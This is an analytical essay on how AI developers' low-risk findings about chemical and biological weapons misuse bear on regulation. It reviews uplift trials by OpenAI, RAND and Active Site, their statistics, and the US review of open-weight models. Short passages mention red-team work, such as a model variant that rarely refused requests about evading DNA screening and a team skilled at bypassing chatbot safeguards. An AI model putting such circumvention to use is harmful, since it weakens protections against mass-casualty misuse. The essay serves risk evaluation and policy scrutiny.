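# AI developers' low-risk findings as arguments against binding regulation

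## What a low-risk finding is and how it can bear on regulation

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. They often conclude that a model would give little help to someone who wanted to make a weapon or attack a computer network. Such a conclusion is a developer assurance, meaning a developer's published statement that its model poses limited risk of misuse or catastrophe. These assurances have become evidence in debates over whether legislators and regulators in the United States and the European Union should place binding duties on the same companies. They can help persuade a legislature or agency to weaken a rule, delay it or not impose it at all, a decision called regulatory forbearance. Assurances may also affect outside scrutiny, which is the examination of a developer or its model by regulators, auditors,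 independent evaluators and others whom the developer does not control. They could reduce that scrutiny, or they could aid it by giving outsiders a published test result to check.

### A finding about Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds that, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the model "offers minimal uplift to low-to-medium resource threat actors" compared with what they can already get from the web. Uplift is how much better a person can do a harmful task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as web search.

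The sentence names Gemini 3 Pro, but Google ran its full set of CBRN evaluations on a similar earlier version, then checked the final one for material changes in capability and gave it limited further tests. The claim covers users with low to medium resources, which excludes state weapons programmes. In the tests, experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, trying to draw out information that would help the specified attacker. Each stage came with a "web baseline", a short summary of what an internet-only answer would look like. The exercise had no control group of would-be attackers using a search engine.

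Google's thresholds describe what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the testers' model refused dangerous requests. The "minimal" benefit in the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios was mostly time saved in gathering public information. In the nuclear scenarios, the model's answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was new. Google described outside testers' results as consistent with its own, though the testers used rather different words. They rated the model's radiological and nuclear misuse potential "moderate", the second of four levels. For chemistry and biology, they found that people with less technical training got minimal and sometimes negative value from the model. Partly because of such results, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*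 (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, since the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model or a release adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. Policy documents often use the term almost interchangeably with uplift, but uplift concerns what a person can do, while marginal risk also depends on how many people would try and what else stands in their way, because it concerns the harm that follows. Both depend heavily on the baseline. To fall within Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a catastrophic outcome must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about as described using existing tools and resources other than general-purpose AI. Excluding AI from the baseline matters because, if last year's chatbots were included, each new model might add only a little to the one before, even as the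 total help available to an attacker kept growing.

The same trained model can receive different risk ratings with and without safeguards. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the company's new model "high risk" for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that safeguards had a similar effect on OpenAI's flagship model. An early variant without the separate classifiers that check for biological content rarely refused requests about evading screening, while every variant with full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that also refused every request.

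Policy debates treat open-weight models separately because anyone can download, modify and run their trained parameters. The developer cannot undo the release or ensure that its filters stay in place. A low-risk finding that depends on filters running on the company's own servers therefore does not apply to an open release of the same model. The risk rating before safeguards is more informative for judging such a release.

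Most of these findings appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Meta calls these documents "preparedness reports", and Google calls them "model cards", which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes as "simple, structured overviews" of how a model was designed and evaluated.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claims "no uplift was detected", "uplift is below our threshold" and "the risk is acceptable" need different evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false. People in policy debates tend to treat them as versions of the same claim.

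In a controlled study, "no uplift was detected" usually means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference between people with the model and people without it. A difference may still exist, because a small study can miss a moderate effect. By OpenAI's own account, the 100-person trial in its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) could detect only very large effects. Google made a weaker claim about Gemini 3 Pro. Its testers did find uplift, but Google judged it too small to lead to severe additional harm.

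A developer that reports "uplift is below our threshold" is comparing a result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers could in principle limit risk itself, defined by the likelihood and severity of harm, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that such limits are hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. The Forum, an industry body, describes developers as converging on a "non-expert uplift" threshold for biology, which a model reaches when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs.

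"Meaningfully" is open to interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, criticised one whose CBRN threshold relied on "material uplift" without defining "material". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines the phrase numerically. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write attack plans for invented scenarios. One group had a pre-release model from the start, another had only ordinary internet access, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Subject experts scored the plans without knowing which had been written with the model's help. Uplift counted as material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, and by a statistically significant amount, both when participants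 wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one.

On a measure that runs from 0 to 100%, such as the likelihood of delivering the weapon, a rise of nine percentage points would not count as material uplift, even if it were perfectly reliable. By this rule, only the radiological plans showed material uplift. In chemistry, the model helped people improve the operational side of plans they had already written, but the improvement fell just short of the threshold. The experts also rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases. "No material uplift in chemistry" would therefore be an accurate summary of the study, but a legislator would be mistaken to take it to mean that there was no uplift at all.

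A model may fall below a developer's risk threshold and still be able to give attackers serious help. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. But it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

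Developers also revise the thresholds, which they write themselves. Google's policy includes early "alert thresholds", which flag that a model may reach the main threshold before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, reached the CBRN alert threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the main one as well. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a benchmark of DNA-cloning problems, though not significantly better on one about troubleshooting virology experiments. It did not reach the alert threshold, which Google had by then revised. Google's explanation is that the revised policy focuses more directly on the extra harm to expect in the real world and less on capability in isolation. That may well be the better measure, but it means that "threshold not reached" can mean something different in 2025 than in an earlier year. Google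 has since added another set of thresholds to the policy, called "tracked capability levels", and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk against both sets.

Calling a risk acceptable is a decision about what to do. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced its revised policy, it listed "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" separately from the analysis of what a model can do. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google first found that the model reached none of its thresholds and then deemed it acceptable for deployment. The second judgement requires weighing benefits against harms and deciding how much uncertainty to accept. Uncertainty alone can change the answer. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. A company may also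 accept a risk that the people exposed to it would not.

Each of these claims supports the next only with an extra premise. A null result supports "below threshold" only if the study was large enough to detect an effect of threshold size. "Below threshold" supports "acceptable" only if the threshold is set at the right level and no risk below it matters much. Nor does "acceptable" imply "below threshold". Meta found the risk from Muse Spark acceptable because it trusted the safeguards, although it thought the model without them was likely to be high-risk.

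### From a finding to forbearance

The most direct way a low-risk finding can reach a lawmaker is for the developer to cite it in a letter to a committee, a comment to an agency or testimony at a hearing. An official may also cite it in a bill analysis, a veto message or the reasons for a rule. An official's citation is stronger evidence of influence, because the official has chosen to put the finding on the record.

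A finding can also reach legislators indirectly, when an academic paper or government report cites the developer's test and a legislator then cites the paper or report. Qualifications can be lost at each step, so that "no statistically significant difference in a small study of last year's model" becomes "research shows no added risk". A company's claim about its own product is also now presented under the name of a university or ministry.

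A law can also provide in advance that a duty no longer applies if the developer finds, or successfully argues, that its model is low-risk. Meta's own policy works this way on a smaller scale. Two company officers assign each model a risk rating, and a model rated "moderate or lower" counts as safe for broad deployment without specific mitigations for the catastrophic scenarios in the policy. In a statute built the same way, the finding would remove a legal obligation, so it would matter a great deal who could check it. The EU AI Act contains exemptions that rest on a developer's own arguments.

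That a finding was available when a rule failed proves very little. Four questions help to establish whether it mattered:

1. Did anyone cite the finding in the dispute?
2. Against which rule did they cite it?
3. Did the decision-maker rely on it?
4. Is another explanation of the outcome just as good?

How much a low-risk finding bears on regulation depends on the proposed rule. A test of whether a chatbot helps novices with biology is relevant to a proposal to restrict that chatbot's release, but has little to do with a proposal to protect whistleblowers. The best evidence that policymakers relied on a finding is a stated reason, or a change to a bill's text that follows the argument made from the finding. Timing is much weaker evidence. There are nearly always other possible explanations for a decision, because opponents of AI bills seldom raise only one objection. In the fight over California's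 SB 1047 in 2024, as in most others, they made arguments about cost and competition as well as about evidence of risk.

The test probably undercounts influence, because companies brief officials in private and a run of reassuring system cards might make regulation seem less urgent without anyone quoting them. But overcounting is the easier mistake to make. If every failed bill were credited to whatever reassuring document came before it, the claim that developer assurances have influence would be impossible to disprove.

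### When forbearance is the right decision

Deciding not to restrict a model can be good policy when legislators have checked that a low-risk finding about it is sound. Binding rules cost money and delay useful products, and rules on open-weight release can prevent research that depends on access to the weights. If a model gives an attacker nothing beyond what a search engine does, restricting it has these drawbacks and leaves the attacker about as capable as before. The effort may do more good elsewhere. After their trial, OpenAI's researchers thought that laboratory access and expertise were likelier bottlenecks for bioterrorism than information. If they are right, that is a reason to give attention to laboratories and suppliers.

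A developer's stake in a result does not make the result false. Gupta and colleagues published an unwelcome radiological finding about a model made by their own company, Amazon, though only after Amazon had retrained the model and it had scored back under the thresholds in a follow-up test.

A sound low-risk finding is a good argument against restricting the model that the developer tested, in the form in which it was tested, but a much weaker argument against a duty to test future models, because the purpose of that duty is to discover when the old finding no longer holds. In April 2026, Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower", citing a substantial gap between the model's abilities and the dangerous level. Ten weeks later, Meta reported in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that the successor, without mitigations, was "high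 risk" in the same domain. The successor scored 93% on a standard set of hacking challenges, up from 65% for the earlier model. The April finding was still true of the April model, but a legislature that had used it to reject a testing requirement would have been relying on evidence about a model that Meta had already replaced.

Opponents of testing duties can reasonably reply that testing is expensive and that a duty written for current threats may be poorly suited to future ones. But those objections concern the cost and design of the rule, and a low-risk finding adds little to them.

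## Three trials of whether chatbots help people with biological threats

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of people a chatbot and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well they do. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, each published a trial of this kind in January 2024. Both concerned biological weapons and involved only written work. The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial in a working laboratory in 2025 and published the results in February 2026. All three reported no statistically significant difference between the groups in their main results, though OpenAI's finding depended on a disputed statistical correction. Only OpenAI's study is a developer assurance, because neither RAND nor Active Site makes the models.

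### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

For its early-warning study, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4, then the company's most powerful model. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating and using a biological threat. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours.

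A specialist who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how difficult they found the tasks. For accuracy, anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones, since a real attempt would have failed at that point. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score much the same as a person who found nothing useful.

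The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, which refused at least once in about 10% of their conversations, compared with about 1% for the experts. The students' scores therefore reflect a model with its safeguards on, while the experts' scores are closer to what the model could do without safeguards.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students, though OpenAI thought these gains might partly reflect the length of the answers, because people using a search engine don't write down everything they find. It saw no gain in innovation or speed. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of at least 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. On almost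 every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

OpenAI summarised this as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, "not large enough to be conclusive". But in discussing the results, its researchers thought the research version of GPT-4 might well increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats. They also warned against relying on significance tests alone, because these mainly guard against false alarms, and missing a dangerous ability could do far more harm than a false alarm.

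### What 25 people per group can detect

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A trial's power is its probability of producing a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. They often give the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

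For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 25 people per group, the answer is about 0.8. An effect of that size would put the average person with the model ahead of nearly four-fifths of the people without it.

Smaller effects could still matter a great deal, and a trial this size would usually miss them. If GPT-4 had raised experts' scores by half a standard deviation, the chance of a statistically significant result would have been about 40%. OpenAI would have needed about 64 people per group to raise that chance to 80%, and nearly 400 per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation.

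OpenAI's tests differed from this textbook case in two ways. OpenAI tested only for improvement, which slightly lowers the smallest reliably detectable effect, to about 0.7 standard deviations. It also applied a Bonferroni correction, which limits false alarms by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each had to meet a 0.1% significance level, and the smallest reliably detectable effect was more than one standard deviation.

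### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction for multiple comparisons. In his account, the correction is meant to restrain researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one turns out significant. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether people gave more accurate answers with GPT-4, and a single test of total accuracy would have addressed it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that on such a test, without the correction, the difference "would be statistically significant".

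Marcus also objected that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each task were a coin toss. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. He argued that the average may be the wrong measure, since a single malicious expert who succeeds could cause a catastrophe.

Two of these points are weaker than they look. The same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the random split put slightly stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. The four-to-one result is the most striking of several comparisons, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about one time in six. Singling it out after seeing the results is close to what the correction is meant to discourage.

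OpenAI's analysis also has a reasonable defence. The company published the effect sizes, the data and the awkward footnote, and it said plainly that the study could detect only very large effects. It had not designated any of its five measures as the primary one, and with so many comparisons, some correction was a standard choice. Dropping the correction after seeing the results would have looked like picking a test for its result, although here the change would have gone against OpenAI's interest.

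Marcus is still right about the headline. "At most" implies an upper limit, and the study had not established one. As a rough check using the published figures, suppose the footnote refers to the experts' 0.88-point difference and to the same kind of one-sided test that OpenAI used elsewhere. The effect must then have been at least 0.47 standard deviations to be significant. With 25 people per group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) extends nearly 0.6 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Its upper end would be above one standard deviation, which most researchers would call large. A fairer summary would have been that GPT-4 without safeguards probably helped experts find information, but the study was too small to measure precisely how much.

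### RAND's red-team study

A week earlier, RAND had published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study of complete attack plans. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had a different chatbot, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. RAND withheld the models' names so that readers would not take the results as a verdict on a particular product. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

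Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility, then met to discuss their disagreements and set the final scores. The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of the two ratings. This penalises uneven ratings, so a plan rated 5 and 1 has a viability of about 2.2, lower than the 3 for a plan rated 3 on both.

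Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 64% of the time. Gaps within individual scenarios were much larger and went both ways. With LLM A, for example, one team scored 1.23 points above its internet-only counterpart and another scored 1.20 below. No team's plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

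Mouton and colleagues estimated that a study the size of theirs could have detected a change of about one point. That estimate is slightly generous, because their figures imply that a true effect of one point would have reached significance only about half the time. They acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

Differences between the teams probably mattered more than the chatbots did. RAND added three teams with other backgrounds, including one whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards. That team scored 5.24, the best result and two points above the regular team with the same scenario and model. However, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the joint discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success mainly to careful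 reading of the scientific literature. When the choice of three people can move a score by two points, twelve teams are too few to isolate a modest effect of the model.

The safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and several teams using it gave up and went back to Google. RAND did not test any model without safeguards, so the study has little bearing on models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The US government's 2024 review of open-weight models nevertheless used the study.

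Despite these caveats, Mouton and colleagues also drew the stronger conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the chatbots of summer 2023. Besides the null result, they had some evidence from the chat logs, where they found nothing that gave a team a critical advantage over the internet. But all the plans were weak, including those written without a chatbot, so their weakness doesn't show much about the models. The report lists three factors besides the chatbots' abilities that could explain the lack of a significant difference. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study design may have got in their way, or a biological attack may be very hard to plan. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that either of the first two could have produced a null result whatever the chatbots were capable of.

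Walsh pointed out a trade-off between the two studies. A company that pays for research into its own product will face suspicion about the result. A nonprofit avoids that suspicion but may not get access to unreleased or modified models. RAND was independent, but OpenAI could use a version of GPT-4 that answered the questions.

### From "inconclusive" to "no effect"

RAND itself gave some of the least cautious descriptions of its study. It wrote in the abstract that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. "Measurably" is accurate, but the study measured the quality of plans, and the risk of an attack depends on much else. In the press release, as Walsh quotes it, RAND dropped "measurably" and concluded that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement. The news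 site DailyAI wrote that the findings had confirmed the view of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that a chatbot might save some time over a search engine but would not help with the hard laboratory work. RAND's teams did no laboratory work, so the study could not have confirmed that part of his argument.

Some retellings changed OpenAI's result in a similar way. A user of the forum LessWrong posted it under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. The post reproduced OpenAI's figures, noted the small sample, and later gained a paragraph about Marcus's criticism, but the title did not change. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described GPT-4 as no riskier than online search and the additional risk as "negligible".

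The general press mostly avoided saying there was "no effect". Bloomberg, as quoted by Marcus, reported "at most" a slight risk, as did Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024). The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* included the warning that the finding was not conclusive, under a headline containing the words "probably won't happen". Gizmodo was sceptical of OpenAI's motives and suggested that the company was trying to calm policymakers. At least one reporter noticed the footnote about total accuracy, and a blogger quoted the passage in *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*.

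Some forum and newsletter headlines changed "inconclusive" to "no effect." The press more often reported OpenAI's finding, a mild improvement in the accuracy of written answers, as a slight risk of biological weapons. The study's design gave OpenAI no way to measure that risk.

Specialists make this kind of mistake too. In their review of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues say that Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested GPT-4, although RAND deliberately did not name the models.

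### A trial in a working laboratory

Both studies from 2024 left open whether a chatbot helps with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, who came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

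The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the work began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome.

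Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with chatbots having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

The trial was large for its kind but still too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

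The secondary results mostly favour the chatbots. The group with chatbots had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). People with chatbots also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the chatbot group completed the step.

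Hong and colleagues did not correct these secondary tests for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each task measures a separate skill. Marcus thought OpenAI should have made the same choice. But one significant result among several uncorrected tests is weak evidence, particularly when the analysis excludes people who missed sessions and so loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

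Because the data were sparse, the researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that a person with a chatbot would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability of some benefit. The paper concludes that the chatbots of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. This conclusion is reasonable and more informative than "no significant difference".

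Participants who had chatbots grew less convinced over the eight weeks that the chatbots were useful, while those without them grew more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavier chatbot use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers could check this.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of this trial's three funders and had a representative on its advisory board, though the trial was not a developer's study. According to the paper, the researchers consulted the funders on aspects of the design but gave them no authority over it.

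### Why a null result is not a finding of equivalence

Hong and colleagues describe their experiment as a superiority trial, and the 2024 studies used the same logic. The researchers start by assuming that the chatbot gives no help, then test whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. If there is too little data, they can't reject it even if it is false.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that a chatbot makes no meaningful difference. Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, the largest difference they would regard as too small to matter. They assume that the true difference is at least that large, and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the data reject this assumption. In practice, the whole confidence interval has to fit inside the margin. For a question about misuse, only the upper end matters, because the concern is that a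 chatbot could make attackers more capable.

The laboratory trial would not have satisfied a regulator willing to ignore an increase of up to 50% in novices' success rate, because its interval extends to an increase of 162%. RAND's result is somewhat stronger. Its published figures imply a 95% interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points on the nine-point scale. They would support a claim that those chatbots, with their safeguards on, did not improve those teams' plans by a full point, but they would not rule out an improvement of half a point. In OpenAI's study, the interval would have reached nearly 0.6 standard deviations even if the experts with and without GPT-4 had scored the same. Ruling out an uplift of a fifth of a standard deviation would take more than 300 people per group.

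The two kinds of test also give developers different incentives. A small sample makes a reassuring result more likely under an ordinary significance test but almost impossible under an equivalence test, so a company that wanted to publish a reassuring result from an equivalence test would have to pay for a large trial.

Choosing the margin is difficult. OpenAI's researchers admitted that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues set a figure in advance, a tenth of the scale, but used it as a threshold for declaring uplift. A plan score that doesn't meet the threshold may reflect a small effect or noisy data, so their method isn't an equivalence test either. Because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people, a cautious regulator might set the margin so low that no affordable trial could meet it. That is a good reason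 to use other evidence alongside human trials, but it doesn't justify treating a null result as if it had met the standard.

### The evidence in late 2026

Chatbots now give novices substantial help beyond what a search engine offers on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without chatbots on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The chatbots often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

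*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one measures the accuracy of answers and the other measures the completion of weeks of practical tasks, but that difference alone does not explain so large a gap.

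A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation on one task from Active Site's trial, using the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. In the original coding, 56 people in the chatbot group had requested the right materials for the task, but only 12 completed it, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work itself. But the notebooks showed that in their last attempts, 27 people had used a wrong combination of materials and four more had used a wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original coding implied.

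Many of the errors came from the chatbots' advice. In a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This undermines the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that manual skill would hold novices back however good the models became. It doesn't prove that novices would do better today, because the 29 may have been the more capable participants all along, and those who chose the wrong materials might have failed later for other reasons. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue more generally that security policy should not rely on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory.

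RAND researchers have also published conclusions very different from those of 2024. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They rely on case studies, including one of an extremist who taught himself complex chemistry, and did not repeat the earlier experiment with newer models. By August 2026, another RAND report had described AI-enabled biological weapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and proposed nine ways to reduce it, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

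None of the three trials put experienced biologists in a laboratory with a chatbot, even though experts gained more than students in OpenAI's study. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old. In 2025, some developers adopted stronger safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help novices. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, AI models had become better at answering biology questions but still had difficulty with a complete design task.

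Developers continue to use small trials as evidence for release decisions. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection described one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* as part of its assessment of the marginal risk of releasing its model Beam. Novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledged that the study was "not statistically significant". The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival model, rather than with the internet alone, so even a firm finding of no difference would not show how much either model adds to a search engine.

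## The US government's 2024 review of open-weight models

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics and civil society about the risks and benefits of open-weight models, then send him a report with policy recommendations. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the work. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July.

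NTIA advised the government to monitor open weights but not to restrict them for now. It concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. No study could prove that restrictions will never be needed. The lack of evidence that they were warranted settled the policy, because developers could keep releasing weights until that evidence appeared. The outcome therefore depended heavily on what counted as evidence of risk and who had to produce it.

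NTIA also had reasons that did not depend on tests of models. Restrictions could slow safety research, push investment and talent abroad, and do little about models from countries without similar rules. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA described its advice as consistent with longstanding US policies that favour wide access to digital technology. It might well have given the same advice even if no developer had published reassuring results.

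### The marginal-risk framework

The day after NTIA's request for comments appeared in the Federal Register, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a method for judging the misuse risk of open-weight models. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, but they also included Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, and employees of GitHub and Hugging Face, which host open models. The paper includes the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of its authors' employers.

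The method adapts threat modelling from computer security. For each kind of misuse, an analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who would do so with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm society already faces without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws, and how well they work.
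4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing, while one that overwhelms an existing defence adds a good deal.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two cases. They found the marginal risk low for attackers looking for flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of a malicious user automating the search with an open model. They found it considerable for fake intimate images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping software had existed for years, but anyone could now adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a laptop, and there had already been real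 victims. The framework therefore does not always favour openness, although its best-known use has been to argue for it.

The team also scored seven published studies, one for each type of misuse, and found that only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. In the biosecurity study, Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked whether releasing the weights of future language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. Kapoor and colleagues thought the study identified the threat clearly and covered existing defences in part, though it left out controls on raw materials and on benchtop DNA synthesisers. They found the other four steps missing. The study did not explain how a terrorist would proceed without AI, or compare a model's answers with what is on the internet. It proposed legal liability and insurance as remedies but gave no evidence that either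 would work.

Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. They concluded that the six studies did not by themselves demonstrate an increased risk. This is a much weaker claim than that the risk is low, just as a null result is weaker than a finding of equivalence.

On biology, though, they went a little further. They wrote in a footnote that two studies had found that "access to language models does not significantly increase access to information" needed for an attack. These were RAND's red-team exercise and OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, both then about a month old. A developer's finding can reach policymakers indirectly in this way. The footnote leaves out the gains in accuracy that OpenAI had reported and its small sample, so a reader could easily take "significantly" to mean "by much". The team also did not score the two studies against the six steps,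 and a trial that compares written work covers the fourth step at most.

Their argument did not depend on the footnote. They gave more weight to the possibility that information is not the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case defences at later stages, such as control of materials, might be stronger.

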